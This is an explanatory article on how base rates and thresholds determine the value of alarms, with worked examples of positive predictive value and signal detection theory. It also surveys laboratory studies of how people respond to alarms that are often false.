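# Base rates, alarm thresholds and why operators switch alarms off

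## How base rates and thresholds decide what an alarm is worth

An automated alarm monitors evidence, such as a radar return, a patient's pulse or a computer's log files, and gives a signal when the evidence points strongly enough towards danger. People need alarms because nobody can watch every dial at once, but they also turn them off. In a short article in 1988, the psychologist Robert Sorkin asked why. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, summarises his article as reporting that operators regularly disabled warnings in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, where the danger could kill someone. Sorkin suggested that the alarms were hindering the people they were supposed to help, because they sounded too often, were unpleasant to hear and were false in many cases.

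Two disasters from the year before fit the description. In January 1987 an Amtrak train travelling at 120 to 125 mph could not stop in time and hit a set of Conrail locomotives at Chase, Maryland, killing 16 people and injuring 174, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) cites a newspaper report that investigators found a warning whistle in the locomotive cab wrapped in tape, and that crews sometimes muffled it because the sound annoyed them. Also in 1987, somebody aboard an American warship off Bahrain turned off an audible radar alarm because its beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the visual warning flashed, and an Iraqi jet's attack killed 37 sailors.

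In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave this behaviour its current name, *disuse*, which means neglecting or underusing automation by ignoring it, overriding it or switching it off when it would have helped. They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that designers often cause these false alarms by forgetting the *base rate*, the share of cases judged by the detector in which the dangerous condition is present. Other fields call this the prior probability or the prevalence. The base rate's effect on false alarms can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but most people's intuitions about it are badly wrong.

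### Four outcomes and two points of view

A yes-or-no detector judges one occasion after another, such as each suitcase on a belt, each second of heartbeat or each pair of aircraft. When danger is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The *hit rate* is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe occasions that set it off. Medical studies call the hit rate "sensitivity", which can be confusing because signal detection theory uses that word for something else.

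Suppose danger is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Most buyers would call that an accurate detector. Over 100,000 occasions it produces this:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| No danger | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct rejections | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

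Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true. That share, about 9%, is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. An operator who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times for each time there is a real danger. The *negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the share of silences during which there is no danger. Here it is 98,901 out of 98,902, or about 99.999%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table. Write p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate. True alarms make up a share pH of all occasions and false alarms a share (1 − p)F, so

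PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The calculation is easier to do in one's head using odds. The odds of danger after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by H/F. Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and H/F is 99, so the odds after it are 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The alarm makes danger about ninety times more probable, but the probability is still low because it started very low. For an alarm to be true more often than not at this base rate, H/F would have to exceed 999.

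Cazares, writing for managers who buy bomb detectors and cargo scanners, describes the two pairs of figures as the developer's and the operator's points of view. Developers test a system on items whose contents they know, and report the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Operators don't know the contents, so they experience the PPV and the NPV instead. In Cazares's invented example, a cargo scanner catches 90 of 100 threats and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Those rates would look respectable in a developer's test report, but only 15% of the scanner's alarms are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) adds that operators can learn roughly what the PPV and the NPV are from experience, but not the underlying technical rates. An operator can therefore be right that an alarm is usually wrong even when an engineer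 is right that it is 99% accurate.

This analysis assumes a sharp line between danger and safety, which often doesn't exist outside the laboratory. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock use the example of the American rule that two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may treat a gap of eight miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, but hardly care about a gap of six in level cruise. An alarm can therefore be correct by its own rule and still call for no action. This is usually called a *nuisance alarm*, and it does much the same damage as a false alarm because operators have no reason to treat the two differently. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1983 study of process control in which only 7% of alarms led the operator to act.

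### The ceiling on PPV

When danger is rare, reducing a detector's false positives raises its PPV far more than reducing its misses. In the example with a 9% PPV, eliminating the last 1% of misses, so that the alarm catches every danger, raises the PPV only from 9.0% to 9.1%. This is the maximum for that base rate and false-positive rate, because H cannot exceed 1, at which point the formula becomes p / (p + (1 − p)F). Raising the PPV to 50% would take a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, and raising it to 90% would take about 1 in 9,000.

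*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small site with a few dozen workstations and servers that produce a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 innocent record in 100,000, still only about 66% of alarms are true. Lowering the hit rate to a more realistic 70% reduces that share only to 58%, so the hit rate matters little here. But with every intrusion caught and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

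At that last setting the site would get about 100 false alarms a day (Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events), and one security officer could in principle investigate them all. Axelsson thought the officer would stop bothering anyway. That prediction concerns PPV rather than *alarm load*, the number of alarms one operator must deal with in a given time, and the two can vary independently. Two alarms a week are no burden even if both are false. In a major incident at a nuclear power station, alarms may arrive at 50 to 300 a minute, by one estimate that Stanton and colleagues cite, and the operator would struggle even if every one were true. Axelsson acknowledged having no experiments on security staff and based the prediction on studies of plant control.

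A false-positive rate that sounds negligible can also produce far more false alerts than true ones. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious profile on any one of them. The chance of matching 15 attributes picked in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 has a false-positive rate of 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If that city also held ten real targets and the system caught all ten, about 4% of its alerts would be true.

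A designer can also change the base rate itself. Cazares sends the 590 items flagged by the invented scanner to a second, more expensive machine. Threats make up 15% of those items, compared with 1% of all items, so the second machine reaches a PPV of 81% with a false-positive rate (4%) hardly better than that of the first. Together the two machines catch 88 of the 100 threats. The figures are notional, and they assume that whatever caused an error in the first machine will not also cause one in the second. Adding a second scanner that reacts to the same harmless density of cheese would help much less.

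### Three things people mean by "false alarm rate"

The phrase "false alarm rate" causes confusion because it has at least three common meanings. It can mean false alarms per safe occasion (the false-positive rate), which is 1% in the worked example. It can mean false alarms per alarm (1 minus the PPV), which is 91% for the same detector. It can also mean false alarms per hour, which depends on how often the detector makes a judgement. The detector in the example gives about 36 false alarms an hour if it judges once a second, but fewer than four a year if it judges once a day.

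Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that papers on intrusion detection define "false alarm rate" in different ways, some per occasion and some per alarm. Several papers used a formula for the share of attacks missed, which doesn't count alarms, and one review compared the "false alarm rates" of different systems even though they had been computed differently. The term causes confusion in human-factors papers too. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that a low base rate will push up the false alarm rate if designers also want to keep misses low. That is true of the share of alarms that are false, but the false-positive rate of a given detector at a given setting doesn't depend on the base rate.

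Testers most often leave out the per-hour figure, partly because it can be hard to connect to the others. Cazares points out that a false-positive rate needs a countable set of safe items as its denominator. A scanner that takes in parcels one at a time has such a set, but a mine detector sweeping a road does not, so its testers count false alarms per hour or per square metre. Where the evidence is continuous, someone has to divide it into segments to calculate a rate, and the size of the segments changes the result. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports a model with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same setting, its measured rate is 5.3% when counted by short interval and 10.0% by longer window, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

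*Evidence of Absence* (2026) converts false-positive rates into false alarms per hour for a system that listens for hazards a car's cameras cannot see. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on the false-positive rate per window of sound became 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so the figure of 58 is based on about six actual alarms and is imprecise. Still, it is useful to remember when reading a specification that a detector with a "1%" error rate can produce about one false alarm a minute.

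Erbacher did a similar calculation for staffing. If 0.37% of network packets raised false alarms, a good rate by the standards of the field, an organisation receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would get about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about twelve an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. Counting by packet makes the problem look worst, and Erbacher grants that analysing whole sessions is less problematic, but the estimate would have to be wrong by several powers of ten for the staffing to be realistic.

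### Separating a detector from its threshold

A device's hit rate and false-positive rate are linked, and signal detection theory describes how. Engineers developed the theory in the early 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. Parasuraman and colleagues note that it works equally well for a person, a machine or the two together.

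The theory assumes that a detector reduces its evidence to a single number, the strength of the case for danger. On safe occasions that number follows a normal bell curve, and on dangerous occasions it follows a second bell curve with a higher average. The curves overlap, so a middling value could have come from either. The *threshold* is the strength of evidence at which the alarm sounds. The hit rate is the share of the danger curve above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the safe curve above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

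*Sensitivity*, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, assuming the curves are equally wide. It measures how well the detector distinguishes danger from normal conditions, regardless of the threshold. It is calculated by converting the hit rate and the false-positive rate to positions on a standard normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. A hit rate of 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle and a false-positive rate of 1% is 2.33 below it, so d′ is about 4.65. A detector with this d′ is extremely good. If one dangerous and one safe occasion are picked at random, the evidence will be stronger on the dangerous one about 99.95% of the time. But if only one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, about ten out of eleven alarms will still be false.

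If the threshold is raised to 3.09 standard deviations above the safe average, with the detector unchanged, only 0.1% of safe occasions exceed it. The danger curve peaks at 4.65, which is 1.56 above the new threshold, so about 94% of dangers still exceed it. Per 100,000 occasions, there are now 94 hits and about 100 false alarms, which raises the PPV from 9% to 48%.

Raising the threshold removed about 900 false alarms and let five more dangers through, or roughly 180 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, which is outside the theory. Under the theory, only a higher d′, meaning better sensors or better analysis, can reduce both kinds of error at once. These results come from the far tails of the curves, the most extreme 1 in 1,000 safe occasions. Real evidence often has fatter tails than the normal curve, and then raising the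 threshold helps less than it did here.

### Where to set the threshold, and when to obey

Let C(false alarm) be the cost of responding to nothing, and C(miss) the extra loss from failing to respond to a real danger. Given some piece of evidence, sounding the alarm risks the first cost if the occasion is safe, and staying silent risks the second if it is dangerous. The alarm should sound when the expected cost of silence is larger, which happens when the odds of danger, given the evidence, exceed C(false alarm)/C(miss). By Bayes' rule those odds are p/(1 − p) times the *likelihood ratio*, that is, how many times more probable this evidence is under danger than under safety. Rearranged, the best threshold is the point where

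likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/p) × (C(false alarm)/C(miss))

The threshold should be higher when danger is rarer or false alarms do more harm, and lower when misses do more harm. A designer who forgets the base rate in effect leaves out the rarity of danger, which is a factor of 999 in the worked example.

For each attitude to misses there is a best setting of the example detector:

| A miss costs as much as | False-positive rate | Hit rate | PPV |
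|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 false alarms | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| about 29 false alarms | 0.1% | 94% | 48% |
| 5 false alarms | 0.03% | 88% | 77% |

So the original setting, with its 9% PPV, is almost exactly what a careful designer would choose if they thought one miss was as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

The operator faces a simpler version of the same problem. The alarm has sounded, and the only question is whether to act. Acting is worth it when

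PPV > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

For a designer who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time is well above that, so the designer will think anyone who ignores it reckless. For an operator who considers a miss only as bad as 5 false alarms, the right-hand side is 1/6, or about 17%, so that operator should always ignore the same alarm. The crossover is at a ratio of about 10, which is also the ratio that *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses to illustrate the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in cars.

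Operators may count a miss as only five false alarms even when their own lives are at risk, as on a locomotive. Part of the reason may be that false alarms interrupt the operator's work and not the designer's. But the two need not disagree about the value of a life, because an ignored alarm leads to disaster only if the operator also fails to notice the danger some other way. An operator who agrees that the disaster is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but expects to spot 99.5% of dangers unaided, has an effective ratio of 5. That confidence may well be misplaced, particularly about an event the operator has never seen, in which case the mistake is in the operator's estimate of how often they would notice the danger, not in their attitude to risk.

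Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences are so easily triggered. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, then running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms but still normal. Strictly, the 99% applies to the faintest noise worth running from, and louder noises will come from lions more often. In the worked example, likewise, the PPV is 9% across all alarms, but an alarm that only just crosses the threshold is true about once in 1,000 times. If both kinds of alarm sound the same, the operator can't tell a marginal one from a stronger one.

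An alarm's value also depends on the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that stop a robot and make it start again when its attempt at a task seems to be failing. For one robot control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but stopping would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate below about 1%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. For another model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. A needless restart throws away an attempt that would have succeeded, and the later the monitor catches a real failure, the less time the restart saves. An alarm is more useful when the response takes little effort. If the operator can look at a camera or a second gauge before deciding, then even the one who considers a miss as bad as 5 false alarms should check every alarm with a 9% chance of being real, as long as looking takes less than about 45% of the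 effort of a needless response.

### The fail-safe habit

In practice designers mostly set thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach, in which the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation from normal so that it misses as few critical events as possible. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) finds the same preference for excess false positives across many kinds of workplace. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value of alarms* (2012) adds that fear of lawsuits strengthens this preference in medicine. The preference is understandable because a miss is a specific event with a victim, and an investigator can trace it to a setting that somebody chose. The burden of false alarms is spread thinly over many people, who mostly don't complain.

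The fail-safe argument is sound if operators answer every alarm. For the designer who counts one miss as 1,000 false alarms, the harm per 100,000 occasions can be added up in units of one false alarm. The low threshold produces 1 miss and 999 false alarms, for a total of 1,999. The higher threshold produces 6 misses and 100 false alarms, for a total of 6,100, so the low threshold is much better. But if operators ignore the low-threshold alarm altogether, all 100 dangers are missed and the total is 100,000. Partial neglect can also reverse the ranking. If operators always answer the higher-threshold alarm but skip more than about 4% of the low-threshold ones, without being able to tell true from false, the higher threshold is better even by the designer's own valuation of a miss.

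This calculation leaves out the delay that a higher threshold causes. When a danger builds up gradually, as when a patient is getting worse, stronger evidence arrives later, so a stricter alarm may be right more often but less useful. This is an argument for early, fallible warnings, but only to the extent that somebody responds to them.

Researchers split that response into *compliance*, which means taking the required action when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which means not acting or checking while it is silent. Compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. A low base rate should therefore reduce compliance and increase reliance, because it makes alarms less trustworthy and silences more so. The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms, even to true ones. Under the decision rule, this change would be abrupt. Manzey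 and colleagues point out that a purely rational operator with no way to check would answer every alarm if the PPV were above the level that justifies responding, and none if it were below, though many people in experiments answer some alarms and ignore others.

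## Laboratory experiments on responding to alarms that are often false

Psychologists have tested how closely people follow the all-or-none decision rule by giving them a demanding main task, adding an alarm that is often false, and recording what they do when it goes off.

Some of the earlier research measured fear instead of action. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (1971), Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable electric shock and used heart rate to measure their fear. That experiment had no false alarms, but Shlomo Breznitz went on to study what happens when the threat doesn't arrive. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, whether people can protect themselves, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores the credibility of the next alarm. Later experimenters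 mostly measured how fast and how often people respond, which is narrower and easier to score.

### Slower answers and fewer answers

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, asked people to track a moving target and answer alarms at the same time. Accurate tracking and quick answers to true alarms earned bonuses, and poor performance brought penalties. The PPV, the share of alarms that were true, was 25%, 39%, 50%, 61% or 75%. People answered quickly when the PPV was high and slowly when it was low. At middling-to-low values, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow.

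Later accounts disagree about where the slowdown began. Manzey and colleagues describe quick answers at 39% and above and a clear shift to slow ones at 25%, whereas *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (Gil, Multer and Yeh, 2009) describes quick answers only from 50%. Either description is defensible if fast and slow answers were both common in that range. Getty and colleagues judged that people's strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. On that view, the slow answers were a sensible strategy rather than lapses of attention, because someone who expects an alarm to be false does better to keep tracking for a moment.

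In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a difficult task and alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The students knew the odds and had 15 seconds to answer, but couldn't check whether an alarm was true. About 90% of them answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*, though Gil and colleagues point out that they tended to answer somewhat more often than that. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. The alarms also had three levels of urgency, with different colours and cockpit sounds. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reports that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

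Unless the PPV is exactly 50%, probability matching gets fewer decisions right than the better of the two extremes, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose a share p of alarms is true and somebody answers the same share, picked at random. They correctly answer a true alarm p × p of the time and correctly ignore a false one (1 − p) × (1 − p) of the time. With a PPV of 75%, that makes 62.5% of decisions correct, compared with 75% for answering everything. Matching has been defended as the behaviour of people who are looking for a pattern, but *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people keep doing it for money even when they cannot identify or exploit any pattern. Many of them also rated the all-or-none strategy as better once it was described to them, so matching looks more like an unexamined intuition than a considered policy.

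### One detector at five base rates

Manzey and colleagues covered a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 students in total. Each student ran part of a simulated chemical plant. The main job was to calculate mentally how much of a chemical to order, and each correct order earned 1.5 points. Meanwhile, containers of finished product passed an automatic quality check at about six a minute. A green light meant the container was fine, and a red light was the alarm. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and gained 2 points for a correct decision or lost 2 for a wrong one.

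The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40% in every condition. Its d′ was only 1.09, far lower than that of the detector in the earlier worked example. The experimenters varied only how often containers were faulty. Base rates of 5%, 18%, 33%, 54% and 81% gave PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a separate group of students was tested at each.

The students first made 100 practice decisions, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong one. The experimenters then showed them a table of how often the detector was right and wrong. After that, the students worked through two blocks of 100 containers.

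In the first experiment the students could not check an alarm. By the second block, the group with a PPV of 10% answered about 16% of alarms, and the groups with PPVs of 70% and 90% answered nearly all of them. For PPVs below 70%, the average response rate was close to the PPV, which is what probability matching would produce.

Most of the students weren't matching, though. Manzey and colleagues classed people as all-or-none if they answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and 35 of the 56 students did one or the other. At PPVs of 70% and 90%, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all alarms. At the three lower PPVs, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all alarms, three answered nearly all, and 16 fell in between.

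The average response rate is misleading for the group at a PPV of 30%. The published statistics imply that five of its eleven members ignored nearly every alarm, one answered nearly every alarm, and the other five answered 47% on average. If the five who ignored alarms are counted as 0% and the one who answered them as 100%, the group averages about 30%. Matching predicts the same average, but six of the eleven were at an extreme and the others averaged well above 30%. The same calculation gives about 15% for the group at a PPV of 10% and 47% for the group at a PPV of 50%.

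Even the students who mixed their responses mostly answered more often than probability matching would predict. On average, they answered 20% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, 66% at 50% and 84% at 70%. At a PPV of 30% they answered 47%, which Manzey and colleagues found was not significantly different from matching, but a test with only five people could easily miss a gap of that size.

Bliss and colleagues found far fewer all-or-none responders than Manzey and colleagues did, and the reason isn't obvious. The wider range of PPVs explains only part of the difference, because half of the students in the three middle groups were also all-or-none responders. The definitions may also differ. Gil and colleagues describe Bliss's extreme responders as answering every alarm or none, which is stricter than a 90% cut-off. In a later review, which Manzey and colleagues cite, Bliss reported that the share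 of extreme responders was as high as 52% in experiments where people could not check the alarms.

### When ignoring the alarm was correct

The payoffs make it possible to say which students were responding well. Answering an alarm gains 2 points if it is true and loses 2 if it is false, for an average of 4 × PPV − 2. Ignoring it gives the same figure with the sign reversed. The two are equal at a PPV of 50%, as the decision rule requires when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. For the alarms in a block of 100 containers, the totals are:

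| PPV | True alarms | False alarms | Points for answering all | Points for ignoring all | Points for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 38 | −68 | +68 | +54 |
| 30% | 14 | 33 | −38 | +38 | +15 |
| 50% | 26 | 27 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 70% | 43 | 18 | +50 | −50 | +20 |
| 90% | 65 | 8 | +114 | −114 | +91 |

At PPVs of 10% and 30%, the students who ignored nearly every alarm therefore earned about as many points from alarms as possible. At 50%, responding or not made almost no difference to the alarm score, but ignoring alarms left more time for arithmetic. The three groups with the lowest PPVs did complete more orders than the other two. At 70% and 90%, ignoring alarms would have lost many points, and no student in those groups did it consistently.

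Students who answered some alarms and ignored others lost the most points at a PPV of 30%. Those who answered 47% of alarms at that PPV could expect about 2 points from them, compared with 38 for ignoring every alarm. At a PPV of 10%, students who mixed their responses lost about 27 points compared with ignoring every alarm. The one student who answered nearly every alarm at 10% lost about 136 points, more than the roughly 112 that a typical student in the low-PPV groups earned from arithmetic in a whole block.

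Manzey and colleagues suggest that the mixers were reluctant to ignore alarms and settled on a compromise. That reluctance would be sound in a real plant. If a miss had been penalised ten times as heavily as a false alarm, responding to every alarm would have been best even at a PPV of 10%. The experiment therefore shows that a complete cry-wolf effect can be rational under certain penalties, but not that those penalties are realistic. Where misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision warnings.

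### What changes when people can check

The second experiment, with 80 new students, let them check whether an alarm was true. The student opened a menu, picked the container and waited two seconds for a heat image, which was always right. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most at a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%, where an alarm is least informative, and to ignore alarms at 10% and obey them at 90%. As predicted, students at 90% most often responded to alarms without checking, but at every lower PPV, including 10%, they mostly checked. Nobody in the 10% or 30% groups ignored nearly all alarms, and only two ignored more than half.

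Oddly, this led people to do better with less reliable alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10% and 95% at 30%, but on only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. At a PPV of 90%, they would have been right 90% of the time if they had responded to every alarm without checking. Since checking always led to the right decision, they must have ignored some true alarms at that PPV without checking them.

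Checking nearly removed the cry-wolf effect because students lost few points by checking a doubtful alarm. Compared with ignoring an alarm, checking it gains 4 points if it is true (2 points earned instead of 2 lost) and nothing if it is false. But checking left less time for arithmetic. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, students completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 when they couldn't check, a loss of about 21 points per block, or roughly half a point per alarm. So checking was worthwhile once the PPV exceeded about 12%, while responding without checking was worthwhile only above 50%. The 12% figure is rough because it compares different students and includes time they spent checking green lights. But it means that at a PPV of 30%, ignoring alarms was the best response when students couldn't check and a clear mistake when they could.

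Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking". By this estimate the label fits only the 10% group, and even those students lost little by it. An alarm with a PPV of 90% is as uncertain as one with a PPV of 10%, and both kinds of error counted the same in points. Yet students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, which is stronger evidence that they were not just counting points. The chemical plant story may have made misses feel worse than the points alone would have. Manzey and colleagues also consider a general bias towards action, in which people mind a mistake less if they made it by following the machine's advice.

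In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two readings instead of one, which took about 14 seconds, almost twice as long. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern across PPVs hardly changed, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. If they had been weighing points carefully, the longer check should have put off the group with a 10% PPV in particular.

Workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, checks took eight seconds again, but 60 students had a third task, which was to open and close valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. With a PPV of 10% they now ignored most alarms, and with a PPV of 70% they mostly obeyed without checking. At 30% and 50% checking was still the commonest response. The change is easiest to see among the students with the least trustworthy alarm:

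| Experiment | Checking an alarm | Students at a PPV of 10% who ignored nearly all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 7 of 12 |
| 2 | About 8 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | About 14 seconds | 1 of 12 (ignored over 80%) |
| 4 | About 8 seconds, with a third task | 3 of 12 |

The groups are small, so the difference between one student and three means little by itself. The average rates are better evidence, and in the fourth experiment the 10% group left significantly more alarms unanswered than any other group. Manzey and colleagues conclude that easy checking together with a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect. However, Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that although ignoring alarms harms safety, cross-checking all of them reduces productivity.

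### How far the results carry over

Dangers were far more common in these experiments than in most real work. Even in the group with the lowest base rate, one container in 20 was faulty, so a real fault occurred every three or four minutes. The detector in the earlier worked example has almost the same PPV, about 9%, but danger is present on only one occasion in 1,000. The students knew from recent experience that some alarms were true. An operator whose last true alarm was years ago, or who has never had one, may not believe this as firmly, and nobody gives that operator a table of the detector's real performance.

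PPVs outside the laboratory can also be lower than any that these experimenters tried. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) report that aviation officials were asking whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. They also cite a 1989 estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, would give 5 million false alarms for each true one. That implies a bomb in about one bag in 95 million, which is too rare to reproduce in a laboratory session.

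The stakes were also small. Students in the first experiment received €7 for taking part and up to €8 more for their score, and each block lasted about 13 minutes. Answering an alarm took a couple of clicks, whereas a real response can mean stopping a process or calling out a crew, so Manzey and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how readily people obey alarms with high PPVs. Their checks also showed with certainty whether an alarm was true, while a second gauge or a camera often leaves some doubt. They do not establish how reliable a check has to be before people will use it as these students did.

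The same people can behave differently in different settings. Gil and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of railway crossings with the gate down and asked whether they would stop, then had them drive through 24 such crossings in a simulator. With the pictures, people leaned towards stopping even when the warning was often false. In the simulator they leaned towards driving on at every PPV tested, from 40% to 83%. They also drove round the lowered gates more often as the PPV fell, although this didn't get them to their destination significantly sooner. Gil and colleagues also summarise an observational study in Ontario, which found that drivers broke the rules unusually often at a crossing where half of the warnings were false, though the observers could not establish why.

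None of these experiments let people switch the alarm off. Students in the plant simulation who lost patience could only ignore each red light, which was easy because the light was silent. A siren is harder to ignore, so an operator has a reason to disable it that the students didn't have. People who ignore alarms one at a time can also still respond when one looks serious, which they can't do after disconnecting the alarm. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) comes closer to studying that decision, with a laboratory experiment that measures people's demand for warning signals of varying quality rather than assuming they want one.

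## Laboratory experiments on trust in alarms and joint performance

Even an overactive alarm is silent most of the time, and much of its value comes from what people can do while it is silent. A pilot who trusts a collision alarm to sound when it should can concentrate on flying instead of watching the traffic display. Counting how many alarms people answer doesn't measure this benefit or show whether a person and an alarm together do better than either would alone.

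In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a simulated production task and a warning light of varying accuracy. The students adjusted only partly to the light's accuracy and kept responding to warnings that carried no information, particularly when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning might have two separate dimensions, compliance and reliance.

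In 2004 Meyer turned this suggestion into a prediction. If compliance depends only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, then false alarms, which mainly lower the PPV, should reduce only compliance, and misses, which mainly lower the NPV, should reduce only reliance. If that is right, a low threshold does harm only when the alarm sounds. While it is silent, operators can safely forget about the danger and do their other work.

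### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, the student had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which changed every 30 seconds. Failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three had a synthesised voice that announced failures with varying success:

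| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Time to report a failure after a true alarm | Students' d′ for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

(For the group without an alarm, the time runs from the failure itself.)

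The miss-prone alarm had the effect Meyer predicted. Students responded to its few alarms as quickly as to those of the perfect alarm, but their joystick control got worse because they had to keep checking the gauge. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were slower to report failures, and less accurate, than students with no alarm.

It also harmed their joystick control, which Meyer's prediction doesn't allow for. The average tracking error was 243 with this alarm and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the other two groups averaged between about 100 and 130. Dixon and colleagues measured this error only in the part of each trial before any failure or alarm, when the students had no reason to look at the gauge. The students were apparently checking it anyway, even though their alarm never missed a failure and the experimenters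 had told them which kind of mistake to expect.

The students may have read the gauge in advance because they expected a doubtful alarm within seconds. This alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and 44% of its alarms were false. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but pointed out that the students took more time, not less, to decide after an alarm. They also suggested that the many interruptions were disruptive in themselves, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop distinguishing between kinds of error and conclude that the whole device is unreliable. With only eight students in each group, the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

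In a later experiment, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made both kinds of error equally noticeable (*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, 2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red or green cue appeared before every image, so the all-clear was as visible as the alarm, and after each decision the students learned whether they had been right. The experimenters measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted a student's threshold for reporting a 3, compared with images that had no cue.

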